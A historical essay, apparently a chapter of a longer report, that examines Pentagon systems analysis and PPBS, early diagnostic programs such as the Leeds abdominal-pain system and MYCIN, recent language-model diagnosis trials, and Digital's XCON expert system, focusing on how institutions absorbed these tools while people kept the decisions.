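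The US command in Vietnam under General William Westmoreland pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam and the southern insurgents could replace them. In May 1967 Enthoven's office examined whether this was possible. The office published its work in a monthly *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, and *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer 1975) reprints every article.

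The analysts reasoned that attrition works only if the enemy cannot avoid it. If enemy units can choose when to fight, they can keep their losses to a level they can bear. So the analysts took detailed accounts of 56 firefights in 1966 and sorted them by how each had started:

| How the fight began | Number |
|---|---|
| Enemy attacked US troops as they landed | 7 |
| Enemy attacked a US defensive position | 17 |
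| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving US unit | 13 |
| US unit ran into a dug-in enemy, largely by surprise | 7 |
| US unit attacked a dug-in enemy it knew about | 3 |
| US unit ambushed the enemy | 5 |
| Chance meeting | 4 |

The enemy had attacked in 37 cases (66%) and had the advantage of surprise in 44 (79%). American commanders had clearly chosen the fight in only eight.

The office then went through the Army's own reports on 77 operations, which covered 9,458 enemy soldiers killed or captured. Where the reports made clear who had sought contact, 62% of enemy losses came in fights the enemy had sought. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysts could classify only 38% of the losses. If none of the others came from fights the enemy had sought, the share would fall to 21%. But a separate Army study of different battles found that the enemy had started 88% of them, and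 the Army had no reason to favor Enthoven's argument.

That same month Enthoven sent McNamara a memo, later published in the Pentagon Papers, about Westmoreland's request for up to 200,000 more troops. Enthoven wrote that, on the most optimistic assumptions, the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 400 a week more than the enemy could replace, which would win the war in ten years. He thought the enemy would more likely hold its losses steady and wait for the American public to give up.

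In September 1968 the analysts used 30 months of data to test whether American operations or the enemy determined the losses, by checking whether deaths rose and fell with the number of operations or with enemy attacks. Across the country, enemy attacks accounted for 84% of the monthly variation in enemy deaths and 87% of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had no significant relationship with either. The number of days that allied battalions spent in the field accounted for about 39% of the variation in enemy deaths. In II Corps, the region that included the central highlands, the pattern did not hold, and neither side seemed to be in control.

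Thayer also printed the Army staff's reply. The Army objected that a side that uses its freedom mainly to avoid combat does not have the initiative in any useful sense. It also pointed out that the two measures were not comparable, because a division-sized operation might include a dozen fights and still count as one. The second objection is good, because a crude measure of operations would hide a real relationship. The period also included the Tet offensive of early 1968, when attacks and deaths both rose sharply, and a few months like that can produce a high correlation almost by themselves.

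The first objection fits a war like Korea, as the analysts answered, but not a war against an enemy that is trying to outlast the United States and only needs to keep its losses bearable. They estimated that the enemy could continue for at least three more years at the very high loss rates of early 1968. In July 1968 enemy deaths fell sharply, although allied operations remained at a very high level.

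The underlying figures also contained errors. *The War in Numbers* describes how the US command discovered in late 1967 that it had been seriously undercounting South Vietnamese combat deaths for almost two years, because the reports left out men who died after reaching medical care. Still, the firefight accounts, the Army's study and the monthly data all support the same conclusion. The analysts were probably right at a time when it could have made a difference.

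### No authority over the war

About 350 copies of the monthly report went out, some of them to the White House, the CIA and the headquarters in Saigon. When the office surveyed its readers in November 1968, 52 of the 55 who answered called the report useful. Its first page carried a notice that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense. Some officers complained that its wide circulation still made it look as if he agreed with it.

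Readers could find the report useful without changing the strategy, because Enthoven's office reviewed budgets and troop levels, while the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Westmoreland controlled the conduct of the war. The analysts had some effect within their role. In 1967 President Johnson raised the troop ceiling by about 55,000, far less than Westmoreland's larger request, though the cost and the politics of calling up reserves probably mattered more than Enthoven's memo. Nobody had asked the analysts how to fight, and attrition remained the strategy until Westmoreland left in mid-1968. Historians still argue about how much his successor changed it.

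Enthoven and Smith gave a chapter of their book to the problems of managing defence in wartime. In the Vietnam War, the numbers that mattered most to the strategy were the body counts, which came from the military command. McNamara's civilian analysts explained why high body counts would not win the war, yet critics often blame these civilians for running it by numbers.

### The services hire their own

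At first the services answered the analysts with appeals to military experience, and often lost. They then began to hire analysts of their own. The Navy set up a systems analysis division in 1966 under Elmo Zumwalt, who became the Navy's top officer four years later. In 1967 the Army created a senior post to oversee its analysis.

The Air Force had Glenn Kent, a general who was good at mathematics. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Enthoven's office and the Pentagon's research directorate were rivals, and that Harold Brown, who ran the directorate, had him examine every kind of programme for limiting the damage from a nuclear attack. He found that the Soviet Union could cancel out American defences for less than they cost to build. McNamara used that result to resist a large missile defence system, which suggests that he cared more about the quality of an argument than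 about who employed the analyst. Kent later ran the Air Force's own analysis office.

This improved the quality of debate but reduced Enthoven's influence. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his office had real authority because it had done calculations that the services had not. Once the services could do them too, they also had the advantages of knowing their own equipment, holding the test data and choosing which studies to publish.

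McNamara left in February 1968. The next administration's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, let the services propose their own programmes within a spending limit, and the analysts went back to commenting on those proposals. His department absorbed the system, keeping the five-year plan, the grouping by purpose and the analysis office. By then every service had people who could use PPBS to defend what the service already wanted.

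### Civilian agencies

Johnson was so impressed with the Pentagon's system that in August 1965 he ordered most of the civilian government to adopt it. Departments had to define their programmes by purpose, write memos comparing alternatives and submit plans covering several years. They had a few months to begin, and most had hardly any trained analysts.

Defining programmes by purpose was hard. School lunches feed children, help them learn and use up farm surpluses, so they could belong to health, education or agriculture. Officials spent a lot of time on such questions, then usually prepared the real budget the old way because Congress still wanted it in that form. In June 1971 President Nixon's budget office told agencies they no longer had to submit the PPBS documents, and hardly anyone objected.

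Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, had expected this. He thought budgets grow by small steps for good reasons. Nobody can compare every programme with every other, so officials take last year's budget as given and argue about the changes. This also reduces conflict. Two senators can both vote for school lunches even if one cares about children and the other about dairy farmers. A system that forces them to agree on the purpose first may prevent the programme from passing.

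In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), Wildavsky added that the Pentagon was a poor model for other departments. It had a group of talented people who had worked on defence problems at RAND for years, and a secretary who understood their work and would fight for it, while the Department of Agriculture had neither. He favoured analysis but wanted to separate it from the annual budget, where it turned into paperwork. In the 1970s he wrote that program budgeting had failed everywhere it had been tried.

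Charles Schultze, who had run Johnson's budget office, answered the political part of this criticism in *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending* (1968). He agreed that bargaining would always decide budgets, but argued that the bargainers still needed to know what they were getting for the money, and that analysts could speak for efficiency, the one interest without an advocate. Another defence was that the civilian version never got a proper trial. In *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), Allen Schick blamed its failure on a rushed introduction, weak leadership and a shortage of analysts and data.

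Wildavsky's "everywhere" was too strong, since McNamara didn't buy a B-70 fleet, which would have cost billions. But Wildavsky was right about why the system worked better in the Pentagon, and Schick's list of what the civilian agencies lacked is close to Wildavsky's list of what the Pentagon had. They disagree mainly about whether more time and staff would have fixed the system in those agencies. The extra time and staff would have helped with the calculations, but Congress still would not have wanted a budget arranged by purpose.

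### The system after sixty years

The Pentagon still uses a descendant of PPBS. In 2003 it added an "execution" stage and renamed the system PPBE. According to the House Budget Committee's *PPBE Commission Releases Final Report* (2024), the process involves some 50,000 people, 30,000 pages, and up to four years of work for each budget.

In March 2024, a commission set up by Congress to review PPBE concluded that the process could not respond fast enough to new threats and technology (Commission on PPBE Reform, 2024). It made 28 recommendations, and the main one was to replace PPBE with a new "Defense Resourcing System". Robert Hale, the commission's chair and a former Pentagon comptroller, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the full change could take up to five years.

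The Department of Defense accepted much of the detail in the commission's recommendations but not the proposal to replace PPBE. Its January 2025 plan, the *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report*, lists 26 initiatives with goals for 2028, such as better training, shared data and clearer budget documents. Congress had meanwhile ordered the department, in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, to form a team to oversee the commission's recommendations, led by the comptroller, whose office runs much of the existing process.

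Several of the more useful changes needed Congress to give up some control. The Pentagon can generally move only up to $15 million between budget lines during the year without asking Congress. The department asked in *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (July 2025) to raise this limit to $40 million for buying equipment and $25 million for most research. It also asked for two years, instead of one, to spend 5% of its operating money.

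Federal News Network's *Congress pushes back on parts of DoD's acquisition reform agenda* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the negotiators who wrote the spending bill let the Army merge budget lines in all 13 cases it had asked for. They rejected its separate request for higher limits on moving money and discouraged the services from asking again, because they saw no "compelling justification or quantitative analysis" for changing the rules. Enthoven used to make roughly the same objection to the Air Force.

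Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had more success with changes inside the Pentagon. He abolished the joint process for approving what new weapons must be able to do and created a board to match those requirements with money, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. In September 2026 the Pentagon launched another team to find waste and shift spending. Officials hope that placing it inside the bureaucracy will make it an "enduring institutional mechanism" (Federal News Network, *Pentagon launches team to find waste, shift spending*, 2026). But in the American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026), published two weeks later, Mackenzie Eaglen expects the current reforms to fade without sustained support and structural change.

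## Diagnostic programs that outperformed doctors

Doctors' judgement is easier to test than Enthoven's views on missiles, which nobody could check against a nuclear war. A surgeon who operates on a patient usually finds out what was wrong.

The best-known comparison of expert judgement with formulas is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, published in 1954 by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota. Meehl called a prediction clinical if an expert weighed the facts in their head, and statistical if a fixed formula combined them. He found about twenty studies that had tried both, on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a mental illness. In one, counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them, and a formula that used only school rank and an aptitude test did about as well. The experts clearly predicted better than the formula in at most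 one of the studies.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compiled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with a formula's. By the count most favourable to the formula, it did substantially better in 47% of them, the experts did in 6%, and the rest were close to ties. Other ways of counting cut the formula's share to 33% and raised the experts' to 16%. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the experts' share at no more than 5%, which is slightly too low. The formula's average advantage was only about 10%, but even a tie favours the formula because it costs almost nothing to run.

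*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few usable studies and concluded that the rules were rarely better than doctors. No rule in these comparisons both missed fewer sick people and classified more people as free of the disease. The results that the surgeon F. T. de Dombal got with a diagnostic program in Leeds in 1971 were unusually good by comparison.

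### Bayes' rule and abdominal pain

De Dombal's program used Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a new piece of evidence should shift a probability. The calculation starts with the odds of one disease against another. For each finding, it multiplies those odds by the finding's frequency in the first disease divided by its frequency in the second.

At the General Infirmary in Leeds, 85 patients in the 1971 trial had appendicitis and 149 had pain with no identifiable cause, so the starting odds of appendicitis against the other were 85 to 149, or 0.57. The percentages below are invented:

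| Finding | With appendicitis | With no cause found | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain low on the right side | 75% | 30% | 1.4 |
| Pain when the doctor releases pressure | 60% | 15% | 5.7 |
| Normal appetite | 20% | 50% | 2.3 |

Odds of 2.3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 70%. The program made the same calculation for seven diagnoses, using the frequencies of symptoms in earlier patients, and ranked the results.

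The multiplication assumes that the findings are independent within each disease, but they often aren't. Two kinds of tenderness may come from the same inflamed appendix, and the program then counts one piece of evidence twice. This makes it overconfident, though it may still put the right disease first.

In the trial, a registrar (a surgeon in mid-training) examined each of 304 patients, and the researchers entered the registrar's first findings into the computer. They withheld the program's diagnosis from the surgical team so that it couldn't affect treatment. The program's first choice was right in 279 cases (91.8%), compared with 242 (79.6%) for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

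The surgeons mostly erred towards operating. They diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients whose pain had no identifiable cause, and more than twenty patients had operations that found nothing. The program would have sent six such patients to surgery. It also recognised 84 of the 85 real cases of appendicitis, while the surgeons left six of those patients waiting for more than eight hours.

Senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the diagnosis had become clearer, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the program. The registrars, who had the same information as the computer, got 77% right. The program weighed the findings better than they did, but it still needed a registrar to press on the patient's abdomen and ask where it hurt. The main reason for caution is that the program's developers ran the trial in their own hospital.

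The surgeons themselves improved during the program's trial. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial closed in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. The researchers thought that the constant feedback had helped, as had having to describe each patient precisely enough for a computer.

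### Eight hospitals

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a much larger test of the program, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients in eight British hospitals. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior one, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the program arrived and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst fell by more than half, from about 24%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

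Most of the comparison was before-and-after, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to the improvement. Some of the improvement also came from doctors leaving fewer diagnoses blank. Blanks counted as errors, and they fell from 14% of cases to 2%.

In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package:

| What the doctor had | First diagnosis correct |
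|---|---|
| Nothing new | 45.7% |
| A structured paper form | 56.7% |
| The form and the computer | 64.8% |
| The form, the computer and feedback on past cases | 68% or more |

The paper form alone accounts for 11 of the 19 points that the form and computer gained together, so a hospital could get more than half the benefit without the computer. The form made the doctor ask every question and write down the answers.

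The program was also much less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its first choice was right in 68% of the cases it was run on, down from 92%. Doctors often skipped it when the diagnosis was obvious, but including those cases raises the figure only to a little over 70%. Junior doctors now supplied most of the findings, and the program could not detect a tender abdomen they had missed. It was still more accurate than the juniors had been on their own, and more accurate than whole surgical teams, which had been right in 57.9% of cases after tests and consultation. But with the program in use, the teams reached 74%, which was higher than the program's own accuracy.

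This is the best evidence for the objection that such programs had less of an advantage over doctors in practice than in trials. Even so, Adams and colleagues estimated that the program would save the National Health Service about £5 million a year in direct costs. Each hospital would need £2,500 of hardware, plus upkeep and, in some places, a part-time assistant. They recommended wider use, but the program never became a standard part of British emergency care.

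### MYCIN

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford University, worked with computer scientists and infectious disease specialists on MYCIN, an early expert system for choosing antibiotics. A patient with a serious infection may need treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the doctor has to guess which bacteria are likely and which drugs would cover them. MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

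Under one MYCIN rule in Shortliffe (1976), *Details of the Consultation System*, if an unidentified organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. MYCIN worked backwards from the question of what the organism was. It found the rules that could answer that question, then looked up or asked for the information they required. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, one rule's conclusion could be another's condition, so the program could follow a long chain of rules before asking the doctor a question.

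The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). The specialists who supplied the rules said things like "suggests" and did not have the frequencies that Bayes' rule needs. If the doctor is only 0.7 certain that the organism grows in air, the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. When a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two numbers, *X* and *Y*, as

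*X* + *Y*(1 − *X*).

A second rule worth 0.5 therefore closes half the remaining gap to certainty, raising 0.56 to 0.78. If a third rule then counts against the conclusion with −0.5, the program uses a different formula. It adds 0.78 and −0.5, then divides the sum by one minus the smaller of their absolute values. The result is 0.28 ÷ 0.5, or 0.56 again.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges several flaws in this arithmetic. For instance, weak evidence adds up too quickly. Five rules worth 0.4 each produce 0.92, even if they all restate roughly the same fact. Some factors also mixed an organism's likelihood with the danger of missing it. This did little harm in MYCIN's field, because the program chose drugs to cover all the most likely organisms and did not have to identify just one.

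Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the cases. The program, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from elsewhere then judged the prescriptions, along with the treatment the patients had really received, without knowing who had written which or that a computer had taken part. Each prescriber received 80 ratings:

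| Prescriber | Rated acceptable, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Best faculty member | 50 (62.5%) |
| Specialist in training | 48 (60%) |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) |
| Resident | 36 (45%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

The test suggests that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists at this one task, though people often cite it as a case of a computer beating the experts. MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, which is no evidence of a real difference, and the test covered only ten cases. The judges also disagreed a lot among themselves, which is why even MYCIN got only 65%. In one case, half of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other half marked it down for leaving out a second drug. The result was still remarkable, because most patients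 with meningitis did not have a Stanford specialist choosing their drugs.

The developers had stopped working on the program by the time the evaluation appeared, and doctors never used it routinely to treat patients. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers' own account, gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. On a busy day the consultation could take half an hour to an hour. Most doctors were already content with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for adding more rules was hard to find, and the computer scientists wanted to move on to more interesting problems. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the program's knowledge out of date.

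The retyping resulted partly from an early shortcut. The team first planned a program that would monitor prescriptions automatically and warn about bad ones, but this would have required connecting the computers of the pharmacy, the clinical laboratory and the bacteriology laboratory. They instead built a program that interviewed the doctor.

### Why the doctors kept the decision

Both programs left the decision to the doctor. De Dombal's team compared theirs to a stethoscope, which a doctor can disregard. In the terms used for the other cases, the British hospitals absorbed part of the Leeds method during the trials and then mostly stopped using it. MYCIN's case is closest to neutralisation, although no one at Stanford had to act to stop it.

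The best-supported explanation for the programs' limited use is the time they took. In the eight-hospital trial, about 30% of the doctors who answered a survey called the system time-consuming when they were busy. Doctors ran it themselves in 44% of the cases where they were supposed to, and a research assistant ran it in another 30%. MYCIN's developers tested the same explanation when they built a successor, ONCOCIN, to help manage chemotherapy. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes to use and replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand. Stanford's cancer clinic began using it, on a limited scale, in May 1981.

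Time can't be the whole explanation, because the Leeds program was fairly quick and came with a paper form in plain English. But a junior doctor had to do the extra work in the middle of the night, and the benefit went to whoever managed the hospital's beds. Even the manager might not have saved any money, since an empty bed saves little unless the hospital closes it or gives it to another patient.

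There is less evidence that doctors were protecting their status. Only four of the 76 who answered the survey after the British trial disapproved of the system on principle, and 94% wanted it to be more widely available. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) asked 146 American doctors what they expected from such programs, on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they rated both a threat to their self-image and serious legal and ethical problems as slightly unlikely (0.32 each). They did not insist that a program never make a wrong diagnosis. They most wanted it to explain its advice (1.42), which MYCIN could do.

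More than half of those doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were probably friendlier to computers than most doctors. Surgeons, whose patients the Leeds program dealt with, accepted fewer uses of computers than physicians did. The doctors were happy to take advice from a program but firmly rejected making one the standard for acceptable practice (−0.80).

Fear of lawsuits could have either discouraged or encouraged doctors' use of diagnostic programs. A doctor who followed a program's wrong advice might have to explain that in court, but *Computers in medicine* (Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely, 1989) argued that a doctor who ignored an available program that reduced the risk to patients might also be liable. Fear of lawsuits alone therefore doesn't explain much about why doctors didn't adopt the programs, at least while few hospitals had them.

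The programs' narrow scope was a bigger obstacle to replacing doctors than to everyday use. The Leeds program covered seven diagnoses, and MYCIN had passed its blind test on one kind of infection. A hospital that bought both could at best have improved its diagnoses, and would still have needed the same doctors to deal with strokes, broken hips and frightened relatives.

MYCIN's method was much more successful outside the hospital. The team removed the medical rules and released the rest as EMYCIN, a tool for building other expert systems. Wyatt credits EMYCIN with encouraging widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

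### Language models against physicians

Language models remove two of the old obstacles. They can read a patient's notes without anyone retyping them, and they are not limited to seven diagnoses.

Their test results are also better. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult published cases. The system had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, and it was right in up to 85.5% of cases. Experienced physicians were right in 20% of a subset of the cases, but they worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. A 2025 version of *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues) used real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. With only the information available on arrival, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right or a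 very close diagnosis in about 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior physicians. The emergency test is more convincing because it used ordinary, messy notes, although the model still relied on someone else to examine the patient.

Giving doctors a better diagnostic program doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The physicians with access could have gotten better answers from GPT-4 but mostly didn't. Members of the public also benefited little from using models in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The models alone named a relevant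 condition in about 95% of test scenarios, but people using them named one in fewer than 35%. Both experiments used models that are now old, but part of the problem was how people questioned the models and used their answers.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports on a trial that OpenAI helped run in 15 Nairobi clinics owned by Penda Health, covering 39,849 visits. An OpenAI model read the electronic record as the clinician filled it in and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake, much as the MYCIN team had first wanted their program to do. Clinicians could ignore any warning. Those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to physicians who reviewed the records, but their patients did not report a significantly better recovery.

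### What a program may decide alone

Regulators have let programs make a few narrow decisions without a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such system to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. It checks only whether an adult with diabetes has more than mild damage, and if so the patient goes to an eye specialist. Its maker accepted liability for its errors, which resolved one of the old objections to diagnostic programs. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink has been certified since 2022 to report chest X-rays by itself, but only when it finds nothing wrong.

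In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs for patients who already take them, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. California, by contrast, has since January 2025 allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified professional to deny insurance coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary, whatever the insurer's software recommends.

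*Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every breast scan. In the trial, software scored each scan, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to a single radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, while still making the final decision on whether to call each woman back.

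In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would overtake them within five years, or perhaps ten. *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American training programmes nevertheless offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of reading images.

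Reading images takes up less than half of a radiologist's time, according to one estimate that Mousa cites. Radiologists spend the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Many of the programs also do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training data, a problem the Leeds program had too. When radiologists get faster, doctors order more scans. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images, and so far it has happened again.

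## An expert system inside a computer manufacturer

In January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation, a large maker of minicomputers in Massachusetts, began using an expert system called R1 in its manufacturing. Like MYCIN, R1 applied if-then rules, but it used them to check customers' orders and work out how to assemble the computers. Digital's staff called it XCON, for "expert configurer". It became the best-known commercial success of 1980s artificial intelligence, and Digital stayed in charge of it throughout.

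### Checking an order

Most computer makers sold a few standard models with limited options. Digital let customers choose almost every part of a VAX, its new minicomputer, from a list of about 420 items. A typical system had about 90 components, and most systems were one of a kind. Some orders combined parts that would not work together, and about a fifth lacked something the machine needed. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the computer. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, one of Digital's own AI specialists, calls this step a bottleneck. Several attempts to automate it with ordinary programming had failed.

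In December 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed an expert system. The manager responsible for the problem wanted to believe him but would not pay for the system, so McDermott first built a small prototype at the university. The prototype took about three months of work and had 250 rules.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes two kinds of knowledge that the finished program needed. The first was about eight facts on each component, such as its voltage, or more than 3,300 facts in all. The second was a set of rules for fitting the components together, many of which nobody had written down. McDermott collected 480 of these rules, largely by showing the program's output to Digital's experts and asking what was wrong with it.

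### How one rule leads to another

Suppose a customer orders seven disk drives and nine tape drives. One of the tape drives is a "master", which has the electronics to control the others. The order includes one storage adaptor, which connects disks and tapes to the processor, and two adaptors for slower devices such as terminals. Three of R1's rules, simplified from the constraints in McDermott's report, then matter:

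1. IF a master tape drive has more than seven other tape drives to control, THEN add the electronics that turn one of them into a second master.
2. IF a storage adaptor has more than eight disk drives and master tape drives to connect, THEN add another storage adaptor.
3. IF the computer has more than three adaptors of both kinds, THEN add an expansion cabinet.

At first only rule 1 applies, because the master has eight other drives to control, while the storage adaptor has only eight devices (seven disks and a master) and the computer has only three adaptors. Rule 1 adds a second master, which gives the storage adaptor nine devices, so rule 2 adds another adaptor. That makes four adaptors, so rule 3 adds a cabinet. If the customer had ordered eight tape drives instead of nine, none of the three rules would have applied. A salesman could easily miss that the ninth tape drive requires a new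 cabinet.

The program keeps a description of the order and the partly built configuration in memory. On each cycle it finds all the rules whose conditions match that description and applies one, which changes the description for the next cycle. If several rules match, it applies the one that uses the most facts in memory, on the assumption that this rule is meant for the special case. The program therefore works forwards from the order, whereas MYCIN worked backwards from a question.

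The real rules are more complicated. One has eight conditions just to start a check for space on a panel. In McDermott's tests, an average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computing. About three different rules might follow each step, so the number of possible sequences was enormous. But R1 rarely had to backtrack, because the experts' rules nearly always let it distinguish a good step from a bad one immediately. The exception was the order of certain circuit boards, where it sometimes had to try a few arrangements.

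### How good was it?

In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that they found 12 mistakes, so at least 38 of the orders (76%) had none. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that the technical editors didn't normally work out. The experts thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses.

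Digital's own experts checked R1's work, which makes the test more convincing than a developer's demonstration. But McDermott fixed the mistakes after every ten orders, so the program improved during the test. He also gives no error count for technical editors on the same orders, so the claim that R1 was better than the staff rests on the experts' opinion and the greater detail of R1's diagrams.

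Digital's managers expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the test, but from May to December 1980 the plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. Two were not the program's fault, because someone had mistyped the order or the person reporting the problem was confused. The other three were faults in the rules or the component data, so R1 was probably wrong on roughly a quarter of orders. R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the combinations customers might order.

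The program got much better. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, say that it configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, faster and more accurately than before. The 97% is the share of orders it handled, not an accuracy rate. Bobrow and colleagues also mention an unplanned benefit. Technical editors had each arranged the parts in their own way, but the program arranged them consistently, so the factory could organise itself around a more standard product.

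### Half the rules every year

The program needed constant work because Digital kept changing its products. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen rules every working day.

| Date | Rules | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
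| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The last jump is suspiciously large, and the 1986 figure was probably out of date when it was published. Still, the upward trend is clear. Some of the growth came from correcting mistakes, but much of it came from new computer models and new duties, such as laying out cables and planning where cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

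McDermott had hoped that separate rules would be easy to add, and they were. But after years of additions, nobody could easily understand the whole program. When he and three colleagues rewrote it in 1980, they got rid of a third of the rules, about half of those by removing duplication and finding simpler ways to do the same thing. By 1987, Soloway and colleagues found XCON's performance satisfactory but thought it was getting harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to deal with this problem.

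Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the system's savings at $25 million a year. The magazine shows no calculation, and the number presumably came from Digital, which by then was selling AI products itself. Some saving is easy to believe, because customers paid only once their machines were working, and one missing part could delay payment for a whole computer. Bobrow and colleagues say that turning the prototype into the 1986 system took more than 50 person-years. At a generous $200,000 each, that comes to around $10 million in total, so the program would have paid for itself even if the true saving were a fraction of Time's figure.

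The $25 million was a small sum for Digital, about a third of one per cent of its 1986 revenue, which passed $7 billion.

Much of what is known about XCON comes from people who built it or worked for its owner. Barker and O'Connor, both members of Digital's expert-system team, review a decade of such programs in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). O'Connor had been R1's main sponsor inside the company since 1979. Bobrow and colleagues, who worked at Xerox, were more independent, but they also built expert systems.

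### Digital keeps the gain

This is the clearest case of absorption in the report. Digital took over the program, trained its own people to run it and kept the savings. At the start of 1981 it also took over development from Carnegie Mellon, with a group of 12 people. It later set up an AI Technology Center and a training programme for employees, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

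XCON could only print diagrams, and people decided whether to build what was in them. When R1 first went into use, the technical editor for the VAX became its "supervisor" and checked every diagram before it went to the technicians. The program had no money, customers or factory of its own with which to take on a bigger role. Its knowledge was also nearly worthless outside Digital, since rules about which Digital disk drive goes with which Digital adaptor are no help to another manufacturer. In Teece's terms, Digital owned all the specialised complementary assets.

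R1 could correctly identify the parts missing from an order, but the customer still had to decide whether to buy them. In July 1980 a factory complained that R1 was adding missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main reasons for building it. The factory did not want to assemble parts the customer had not agreed to buy. Its practice was to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott was shocked, then changed the program to configure each incomplete order twice, with and without the extra parts.

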